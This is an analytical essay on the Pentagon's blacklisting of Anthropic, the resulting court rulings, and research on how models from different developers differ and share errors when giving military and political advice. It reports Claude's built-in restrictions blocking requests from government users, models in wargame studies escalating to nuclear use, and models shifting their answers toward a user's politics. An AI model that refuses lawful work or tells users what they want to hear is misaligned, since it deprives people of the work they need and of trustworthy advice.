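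Smaller firms also had to replace Claude. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes Alexander Harstrick of the investment firm J2 Ventures, who said that ten of its companies had backed away from Claude for defense work and were already replacing it. They left because the Pentagon, their customer, had quarreled with Anthropic over its limits on Claude's use, although none of them had done so themselves.

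### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth's determination rested on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts disagreed.

Lin ruled first, on August 27, in a case about a procurement law, Section 3252. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond first, and had no sound basis for calling it a supply chain risk. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with deployed models. Their remaining argument was that the government could not "trust" a company that had criticized the department in the press. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation,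 and that the government was discussing collaboration on the company's newer Mythos model as she wrote.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas gave several grounds for the department's fear. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also recently arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way, which left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. On the free-speech claim, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions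 about regulating AI.

Much of the case depended on the meaning of two verbs, "manipulate" and "deny." Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic read the list as a description of hostile acts. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean only to arrange or control skillfully, and "deny" to mean only to decline to grant. On that reading, motive is irrelevant, and a developer that openly trains its model to refuse a task has manipulated the design so as to deny a use.

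Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing to enforce a limit the department finds unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty". CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees with her and warns that ordinary license terms now expose a contractor to exclusion.

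Henderson's point is strong whichever reading of the verbs is correct. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. If trained refusals are enough to meet the definition, all the suppliers meet it, and the department can choose which to treat as a danger.

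The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest on whether a customer may drop a supplier. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not order it to keep using Claude. She struck down a much broader ban, which barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The 2018 act, as Katsas described it, covers the department's own contracts and the subcontracts that serve them. The second ruling allows a buyer to remove a developer's model from its own systems and from the tools it buys from contractors, without the wider boycott that Lin condemned.

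The removal went ahead despite the litigation. A week after Lin's decision, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon was keeping the exclusion, although the administration was divided over the company. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that the department skipped the notice that Congress required. The court had not decided the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed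 panels that sided with the executive branch.

### A company's veto, or a customer's punishment

The officials' case for alternatives is strongest on uncertainty in the middle of an operation. A senior administration official argued in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that there is a large gray area around what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with Anthropic over each use or have Claude block one unexpectedly. An officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand whether the tool will be available. Another argument is accountability, since voters can remove a government that misuses a lawful power but have no such control over a software company. Amodei conceded much of this in February when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

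But "veto" overstates Anthropic's power. The company had no technical control over Claude on Pentagon systems, so it could only complain, sue or decline to renew. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, which seems to conflict with the D.C. Circuit's account of a dispute over an operation in progress. Both could be true if Anthropic asked whether its terms applied but did not oppose the operation itself. Even so, a commander would want to avoid such a question from a supplier at the wrong moment.

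The "any lawful use" clause would have left some uncertainty, because the refusals that the D.C. Circuit cited came from restrictions built into Claude. Even if Anthropic had signed, Claude might still have declined a lawful task. A second developer's model helps somewhat with both disputed terms and refusals.

The designation becomes harder to defend if alternatives solve the problem, because before excluding a supplier under the 2018 act, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth had told Amodei on February 24 that he had many other vendors to choose from, and a buyer in that position can stop buying. The government can fairly reply that contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the department, so ending the department's own purchases would not have removed it. But an instruction about those products would have solved that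 problem, and Hegseth's February directive went far beyond them.

Lin, however, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. Senator Warren similarly complained in July that the department was using rival suppliers as leverage. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warns that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic offered evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed this "relatively contained risk" to one private company against the danger of judges managing military supply during a war.

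Lin's argument about motive is the stronger one, at least for the broadest measures. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term fully explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why a contractor should be forbidden to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. The hedge only requires the department to be able to leave a supplier, not to punish it. Punishment makes it harder for the next developer to insist on a limit, including one that a later administration or Congress might want.

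### Whether the remaining suppliers are more alike

A standard "any lawful use" clause makes the suppliers' contracts more alike, but it doesn't by itself remove the differences in their models' advice. The D.C. Circuit's decision also bears on the models themselves, because the majority counted the restrictions inside the model as part of the risk. Katsas's description of those restrictions included the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, and quoted Amodei on the character and values this training is meant to produce. A developer that wants to remain a supplier now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its government models. It also has a reason to publish less about the values it trains in, since what Anthropic disclosed was used against it. If other companies disclosed less as a result, customers would find it harder to learn which way their adviser leans.

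OpenAI's agreement in February is evidence that suppliers' terms do not simply converge. The company announced it within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and, by Scientific American's account, at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for full flexibility. After a backlash from the public and its own staff, it added surveillance guardrails of the kind Anthropic had wanted. So the terms did not end up identical, and the department accepted some version of a limit that it had refused to take from Anthropic. It is harder to judge how firmly the new wording binds the department, because the government has redacted so much of the contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Staff pressure helps keep these companies different from one another, and a procurement office has little control over it.

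Maven's users went from relying on Claude to having a choice of two models, even though the exclusion removed one developer. The dispute helped bring this about, because it forced the department to add other suppliers within months, which it had put off while Claude was working well. But the department could have added the two developers without removing Claude. An analyst on Maven could then have put the same question to models from three companies, including the one that had disagreed with the department most openly. How much the analyst lost depends on whether Claude would have answered differently.

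## How far advice differs from one developer's model to another's

Models from different developers give measurably different advice about the use of force, but almost identical advice on some related questions, such as whether a country should build nuclear weapons. A second developer's model therefore helps offset the first developer's leanings on some subjects but adds little on others. Officials can't easily guess which subjects, because models that agree in one area often differ in another.

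### Advice in a crisis

The early evidence came from wargames. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight countries in a simulated conflict. Most of the models escalated it, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partly repeated the experiment, explains that each action earned points, from minus 2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The 2024 study drew attention to the danger, but its models are long out of date.

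*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice that seven models from six developers would give a government. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. They wrote 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then inserted different countries to make 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible responses.

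The differences between models were statistically significant only on escalation. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force least often, while Alibaba's Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta recommended it most. On questions with only two options, Qwen2, the small Llama and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended that the United States and Britain use force in more than half of their answers. A buyer would have gained little from adding a second developer's model for advice on cooperation and alliances.

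Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues returned to the subject with newer models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They put 151 scenarios to eight models and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear force least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Both models are Chinese, so a developer's nationality was a poor guide to how often its model chose a nuclear option.

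| Subject | Scenarios | Pairs of models, out of 28, that differed significantly | Questions on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation in a crisis | 76 | 27 | 43% |
| Joining arms control agreements | 25 | 10 | 65% |
| Stopping another state's nuclear program | 25 | 5 | 63% |
| Building nuclear weapons | 25 | 0 | 99% |

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team wrote three times as many escalation scenarios as any other kind, and a larger sample makes differences easier to detect. But the agreement in the last row is real, because nearly every answer from every model advised against building the weapons.

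A model's advice on one subject also did little to predict its advice on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against joining arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A buyer who chose a second model because it was more hawkish than Claude in a crisis could find it more conciliatory on arms control.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

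Those percentages rest on very few games. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so the gap between Claude and Gemini amounts to one appearance. Deadlines were associated with a much larger difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

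Payne's results also reverse the ranking in the two benchmarks, where Claude was among the more restrained models. Both the model versions and the task were different, and a model trying to win a game has reasons to escalate that an adviser choosing from a list does not. Calling one developer's model hawkish therefore means little unless the task is specified.

Models with different tendencies can still respond to a change in the same way. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games with four models whose readiness to start a war differed substantially, but changes in the game's conditions moved all four in the same direction. If time pressure, for example, made two advisers more warlike by the same amount, officers who compared their answers would still see the usual gap and might not notice the shift.

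### Political leanings

The best-known claim that developers pass their politics on to their models comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that had written it and asked how favorable the writer seemed toward the figure. They didn't ask the models for their opinions because they suspected that models answer political questionnaires unnaturally and inconsistently.

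Models from Western countries, China, Russia and the Arab world favored different kinds of people, and their preferences also varied with the language of the question. Among American models, Gemini was the most favorable to figures associated with progressive causes such as equality and environmentalism. Grok was at the other end and favored figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

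Later work supports only part of this picture. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played conversations, on a scale from minus 100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Claude scored about 25, Gemini 28 and GPT 29, so the OpenAI and Anthropic models were close to Gemini. Grok averaged minus 8, which was not statistically distinguishable from neutral, and its scores varied nearly four times as much as most other models' did. Both studies found that Gemini and Grok differ, but they disagree on where the OpenAI and Anthropic models fall relative to those two.

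*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested the claim about creators directly and found little support for it. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in. All the models landed in a narrow band left of center, and a model's country of origin did not predict its position. Leading models from different families agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians from the same party do. Barmettler concluded that a market with many developers can give an illusion of political diversity. However, he used this questionnaire only in German, so its results could not show the differences between languages that Buyl and colleagues had found.

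His second experiment complicates that conclusion. He showed nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendum proposals and asked each model to vote yes or no. Eight models answered often enough to analyze. Their answers were closer to the political center than in the first experiment, but differed more from one another. GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision on 47 of the 48 proposals, while Grok matched it on about 60 percent.

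But Grok voted yes only three times, and it rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. An official who added Grok as a second adviser would get plenty of disagreement but learn little about any particular proposal, because Grok's votes seem to have depended little on the merits.

Developers also differ in whether their models answer at all. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers. The simulated user revealed a political identity in small talk and then asked a direct question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT refused to take a position in 7 percent of its responses. The other five systems refused in at least 76 percent, and Google's Gemma always refused. Claude took a position 35 percent of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with other users.

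Most of the systems that did answer moved toward the user's view. Two officers with different politics could therefore get different answers from the same model. Models from two developers might also agree only because both moved toward the same officer's view.

### How the question changes the comparison

The list of permitted answers can create a difference between models or hide one. In Jensen and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, Gemini looked inclined to use force when its only choices were to use force or not. When it could also threaten force, it mostly chose that, and its tendency to escalate disappeared. A study with only the two-option questions would have made Gemini look much less like Claude.

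The arms control results in the table above may have a similar flaw, because the models could only choose to cooperate or refuse. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions and allowed "None of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 answers proposed cooperating on conditions. Two models that both favor conditional cooperation can appear to disagree if, without that option, one chooses to cooperate and the other refuses.

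Scoring each refusal as a middle position also makes a model that rarely answers look moderate. Timoneda found that DeepSeek looked fairly moderate on abortion by this method. In the minority of cases where it answered, though, it gave almost completely anti-abortion replies to strongly conservative users and liberal replies to everyone else.

Wording has a smaller but still substantial effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared political questions that differed only in their contested terms, the words that one side of a dispute prefers. Changing these terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of comparisons for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models.

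Language can matter more. In Barmettler's tests, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98 percent of the referendums, while Mistral's model did so on only half. Mistral's model voted yes 17 percent of the time in German and 82 percent in Romansh, though it refused many of the Romansh questions. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

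The crisis-planning cell was right to give both models an identical brief. If the officers had reworded it for the second model, they could have mistaken the effect of the new wording for a difference between developers. But they tried only one wording, and another might have made the two lists more similar or more different. Giving both models several versions of the brief would show which differences persist.

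### Developer, version or chance

Two developers' models can answer a question differently because the developers trained them differently. The difference can also come from which versions the developers were selling at the time, or from chance, since a model can answer the same question differently if asked again.

Suppose developer A's model ranks naval escorts first in three runs out of ten, and developer B's does so in six out of ten. If the officers ask each model once, the two answers will differ on whether escorts come first 54 percent of the time. If they ask developer A's model twice, its two answers will differ 42 percent of the time. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a difference between developers. In 12 percent of comparisons between the two models, escorts would come first on A's list and not on B's, which would suggest the reverse of the true difference. The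 officers would have to ask each model a few dozen times to measure the gap with any confidence.

Real models vary at least this much on some questions. In the nuclear benchmark, DeepSeek gave the same answer in all five runs on 25 percent of escalation questions, and Gemini on 72 percent. Across all the models, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 24 percent of these questions. The team shuffled the options each time, which may account for a little of the variation.

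Models answer more consistently on other tasks. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asked Claude the same moral questions two to four weeks apart and got the same answer at least 97.5 percent of the time. The figure for GPT was 85.6 percent over a period of days.

Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies. In the 2025 benchmark, Meta's small Llama model recommended force 26 percentage points more often than its larger one. An agency that replaces a developer's large model with a cheaper one from the same developer may change the advice it receives as much as if it had switched developers.

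Evidence about successive versions is more limited. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Its average position had barely moved, so a simple bias score would not have shown the change. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and found that six moved left and six moved right, but he had too few pairs to detect a modest trend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of such changes because none states how small a change its method could detect.

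*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) comes closest to measuring all three sources together. Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev asked five chatbot setups, from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from minus 5 to plus 5. When he asked the same setup again on the same day, its score changed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Scores from different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 was also within that range, though their scores were closer to each other than to those of the other companies' models.

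So changing the model affected these judgments roughly twice as much as repeating the question, but seldom reversed them. Two different setups disagreed about whether an action was good or bad in about 4 percent of comparisons, and Gemini's own answers conflicted almost that often. Vasilyev also found three changes in the services during the month, which users of the chat interfaces could hardly have noticed. Anyone who compared the chatbots only once could have mistaken the effect of one of these changes for a lasting difference between developers.

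| Study | Separates developers | Separates versions or models from one developer | Separates chance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Only two sizes of Llama | Partly: five runs for closed models only |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes: five runs of every question |
| Payne | Weakly: 21 games | No | No |
| Barmettler | Yes | Weakly: 12 pairs | No: settings that suppress chance |
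| Timoneda | Yes | Two versions of Grok | Yes: 50 conversations for each condition |
| Vasilyev | Yes: three developers | Partly: two Claude models | Yes: two runs a day for 30 days |

None of the three crisis studies in the table compares an older and a newer version of the same model on the same scenarios. The two benchmarks by Jensen and colleagues cover successive generations from several developers, but the scenarios changed along with the models, so the results can't show whether Claude or GPT has become more willing to recommend force.

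### The complaint about the 2025 awardees

When the Pentagon announced its awards in July 2025, Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* called the models "rife with ideological bias" and singled out two of the four companies, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes rights to housing and paid holidays. The constitution also told Claude to prefer answers less likely to offend people from less industrialized, rich or capitalist countries. The magazine thought this a strange instruction for a model that serves the American military. It also complained that xAI had published almost nothing about Grok's values. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, considered this lack of disclosure the bigger problem.

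The complaint rests mainly on what the companies had or had not published, but tests of the models' answers support part of it. On abstract political questions, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lean left of center by similar amounts. In Vasilyev's study, the Anthropic and Google models on average scored the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations positively and those of both Trump administrations negatively. He had told the models to judge by empirical evidence but had no correct answers to compare theirs with, so the scores alone cannot show whether the models were biased or had assessed the policies accurately.

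The evidence does not support the worry that Claude's constitution turns it against American interests in a crisis. In the 2025 benchmark, the models tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the nuclear benchmark, most models chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States. The two results differ in direction, and neither identifies Claude as a model that restrains the United States. Jensen and colleagues add that some differences in the advice given to each country may be sound strategy, since nuclear powers have different doctrines.

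A model's leanings on domestic politics also seem to be a poor guide to its military advice. Gemini and GPT scored one point apart on PoliticsBench, yet their predecessors differed widely on the use of force when the 2025 benchmark offered two options. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but it gives an agency reason to test models on the subject where it needs advice.

The concern about Grok is harder to dismiss. It was the most erratic model on PoliticsBench and rejected nearly every Swiss referendum proposal. Jensen and colleagues' two benchmarks and Payne's games did not include it. Since the Pentagon replaced Claude on Maven with ChatGPT and Grok, Maven's users have had a choice of two models, but those benchmarks and games cover only ChatGPT's developer.

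Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, defended the awards to Reason, saying that their equal size suggested the Pentagon would compare the companies' models and stop using inferior ones. Comparison could well reveal Grok's tendency to vote no. It would be less likely to reveal the mild leftward lean that the other three models share, because an official who checked Claude against Gemini would get similar answers from both.

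### From public models to classified systems

These studies tested publicly available models, but the military often uses different ones, such as Claude Gov. The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for models that seldom refuse. If military tuning only reduced refusals, the crisis results might change little, because the models rarely refused these questions. In the 2025 benchmark, the highest reported refusal rate for advice on using force was just over 4 percent, for Claude when it advised Russia. But training can have unintended effects, and a model trained to comply more readily might also come to favor different options.

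The system around a model can also change its advice. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own system prompt, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain models they tested. Two developers' models may give more similar advice if a contractor supplies both with the same doctrine and intelligence reports, while a single model's advice may vary if two contractors write different instructions for it. An outsider cannot tell which effect is larger on Maven or any other classified system. Staff with access could find out by testing both models several times on the same past crises.

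The benchmarks also do not show which advice is better. Jensen and colleagues did not put their scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether experienced officials would choose nuclear options closer to 8 or 23 percent of the time. The team leaves open whether a model's tendencies change the decisions of the people it advises. An officer who asks for options and then argues with the answer may make a decision that neither model recommended.

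The main limitation of both benchmarks for the planning cell is that they supplied the options. Developer A's model never listed boarding, and a multiple-choice question cannot reveal such an omission because the researcher has already written the list. The "None of the above" test came closest to revealing omissions because it let the models propose their own options. They did so in 40 of 136 answers, mostly by combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them. Two of the authors had to read and classify those 40 proposals by hand, and an agency that wants to know what its adviser leaves out will need people with the expertise to do the same.

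## What agreement among several models is worth

An official will trust an answer more if three developers' models agree on it than if it comes from one model. How much more trust the answer deserves depends on whether the models err independently. Leading models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. On questions of values, agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

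### Three ways to use several models

An agency with several models can use each for different work, such as Gemini for intelligence summaries and ChatGPT for planning. Software can also divide the work by sending each question to the model it rates best. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a small GPT model chose among 15 models this way and sent every question to the same one.

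The agency can instead keep a second model in reserve in case the first fails. Either way, each question gets only one developer's answer.

Only the third arrangement, in which every model answers the same question, lets the agency detect a model's leaning by comparing answers. The agency has to pay for each answer and have someone read them all, which is well worth doing for advice on whether to use force but hardly worth it for a travel memo.

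### Three advisers and one question

Suppose the crisis-planning cell asks three advisers whether the neighboring state will reopen the strait within a month. The answer will be known by then, and each adviser is wrong on 20 percent of such questions.

If the advisers err independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, since any one of the three could be the one that is right. A majority is therefore wrong with probability 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4 percent. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so they agree on 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.520 of questions. Of those unanimous answers, 0.008 / 0.520, or 1.5 percent, are wrong.

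Now suppose that on half of all questions the advisers rely on the same material, so they are all wrong together with probability 0.2 and all right otherwise. On the other half they err independently, as before. The majority is wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.104 = 0.152. All three are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, and all three are right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656. All three now agree on 76.0 percent of questions, and 13.7 percent (0.104 / 0.760) of their unanimous answers are wrong.

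The correlation between the errors of any two of these advisers is 0.5. Both are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, which is halfway between 0.04, the probability if their errors were independent, and 0.2, the probability if they always erred together.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent advisers | Advisers with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 656 |
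| One wrong | 384 | 192 |
| Two wrong | 96 | 48 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 104 |
| Majority wrong | 104 (10.4%) | 152 (15.2%) |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 8 of 520 (1.5%) | 104 of 760 (13.7%) |

The second group's majority is still wrong less often than a single adviser. But a unanimous answer from this group is about nine times as likely to be wrong as one from independent advisers, and the official sees unanimous answers more often. When the advisers split two to one, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time in both columns, which is no better than asking one adviser, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two.

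The correlation between advisers' errors is not enough to determine how much their agreement is worth. At a fixed error rate and a correlation of 0.5, all three advisers could be wrong on anywhere from 4 to 12 percent of questions, depending on how their errors overlap. Chen proves the general point and recommends measuring that percentage directly, on questions with known answers. No method of choosing among the advisers' answers can succeed on questions they all get wrong.

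### Programs that failed together

Engineers encountered this problem decades ago. They hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and using the majority result. They assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

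Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it and ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if each version failed independently at its own rate. Eight versions failed together on two of those tests.

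About half of the faults involved more than one program, and in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis the shared faults involved students from both universities. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that redundancy may provide less reliability than would be expected if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

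In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents running models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against 115 expected. Even so, voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Similarly, using several suppliers protects well against one bad model, but much less against a mistake that most of them share.

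### How often leading models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

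After the researchers controlled for accuracy and other features, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points to the overlap on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who adds a second developer therefore removes a small part of the overlap, and may bring some of it back by choosing the two most accurate models available. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that similarity rises with accuracy, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

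More recent models also tend to get the same questions wrong. Chen measured average error correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions, for 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0.5 used in the worked example is only slightly pessimistic. Errors were less correlated between models from different developers than between models from the same developer, but only by 0.02 on one set and 0.07 on the other.

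Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *n* advisers have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The three correlated advisers above are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6.

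When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the people disagreed among themselves too. Legal questions are closer to government work and have firmer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

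An agency that knows which model is best at a task may therefore do better to rely on that model than to take a vote among several. But it seldom knows which model gives the best advice on strategy, and even the most accurate model has its own leanings.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the best case for agreement as evidence. Liu compared two ways of choosing among the same candidate answers to 30 competition mathematics problems. The answer that most of four models from different developers gave was right 57 percent of the time, while the most common answer from repeated runs of one model was right 37 percent of the time. The four models never all agreed on a wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 3 percent of graduate science questions and 14 percent of general-knowledge questions.

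Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that make independent errors rarely give the same one. Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong, however, all give the same answer, because only one wrong answer is possible. The planning cell would therefore learn more if its three advisers agreed on how many ships could use another route each week than if they all said yes when asked whether rerouting was possible.

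Models still share mistakes when they write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. When Chen had models do this with science questions, every model failed on the same 12.7 percent. Researchers disagree about how similar models' answers are on questions with no fixed answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined a well-known claim that models' answers are strikingly uniform. They attributed much of the similarity to the models answering the same prompt, though some remained after they accounted for that.

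Choosing models that differ from one another makes their majority vote somewhat more accurate. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models wrote by testing how well their responses compressed together. Majority votes by the most varied groups of five gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups.

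Choosing more accurate advisers can reduce shared errors more than choosing more varied ones. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) express the chance that two advisers accept the same false claim as the product of their error rates plus a term for the correlation between their errors. If each adviser is wrong 20 percent of the time, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers that chance from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Cutting both error rates to 15 percent instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8 percent.

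### Why separately trained models err alike

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so all the models can learn a common misconception. The training that follows is also similar. People or other models score a new model's answers, and the developer trains it toward the answers that score well. If the raters at each company prefer cautious, balanced replies, the models will acquire similar habits even if the companies never consult one another.

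A developer can also train its model on answers that another company's model wrote, and so copy some of that model's mistakes and leanings. Buyers may have no way of knowing. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Whatever the reason, an agency that bought both models would have gotten nearly the same mistakes from each.

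Using other models as graders could have a similar effect. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer that uses a rival's model to grade its own model's training answers may therefore be rewarding its model for resembling the rival's.

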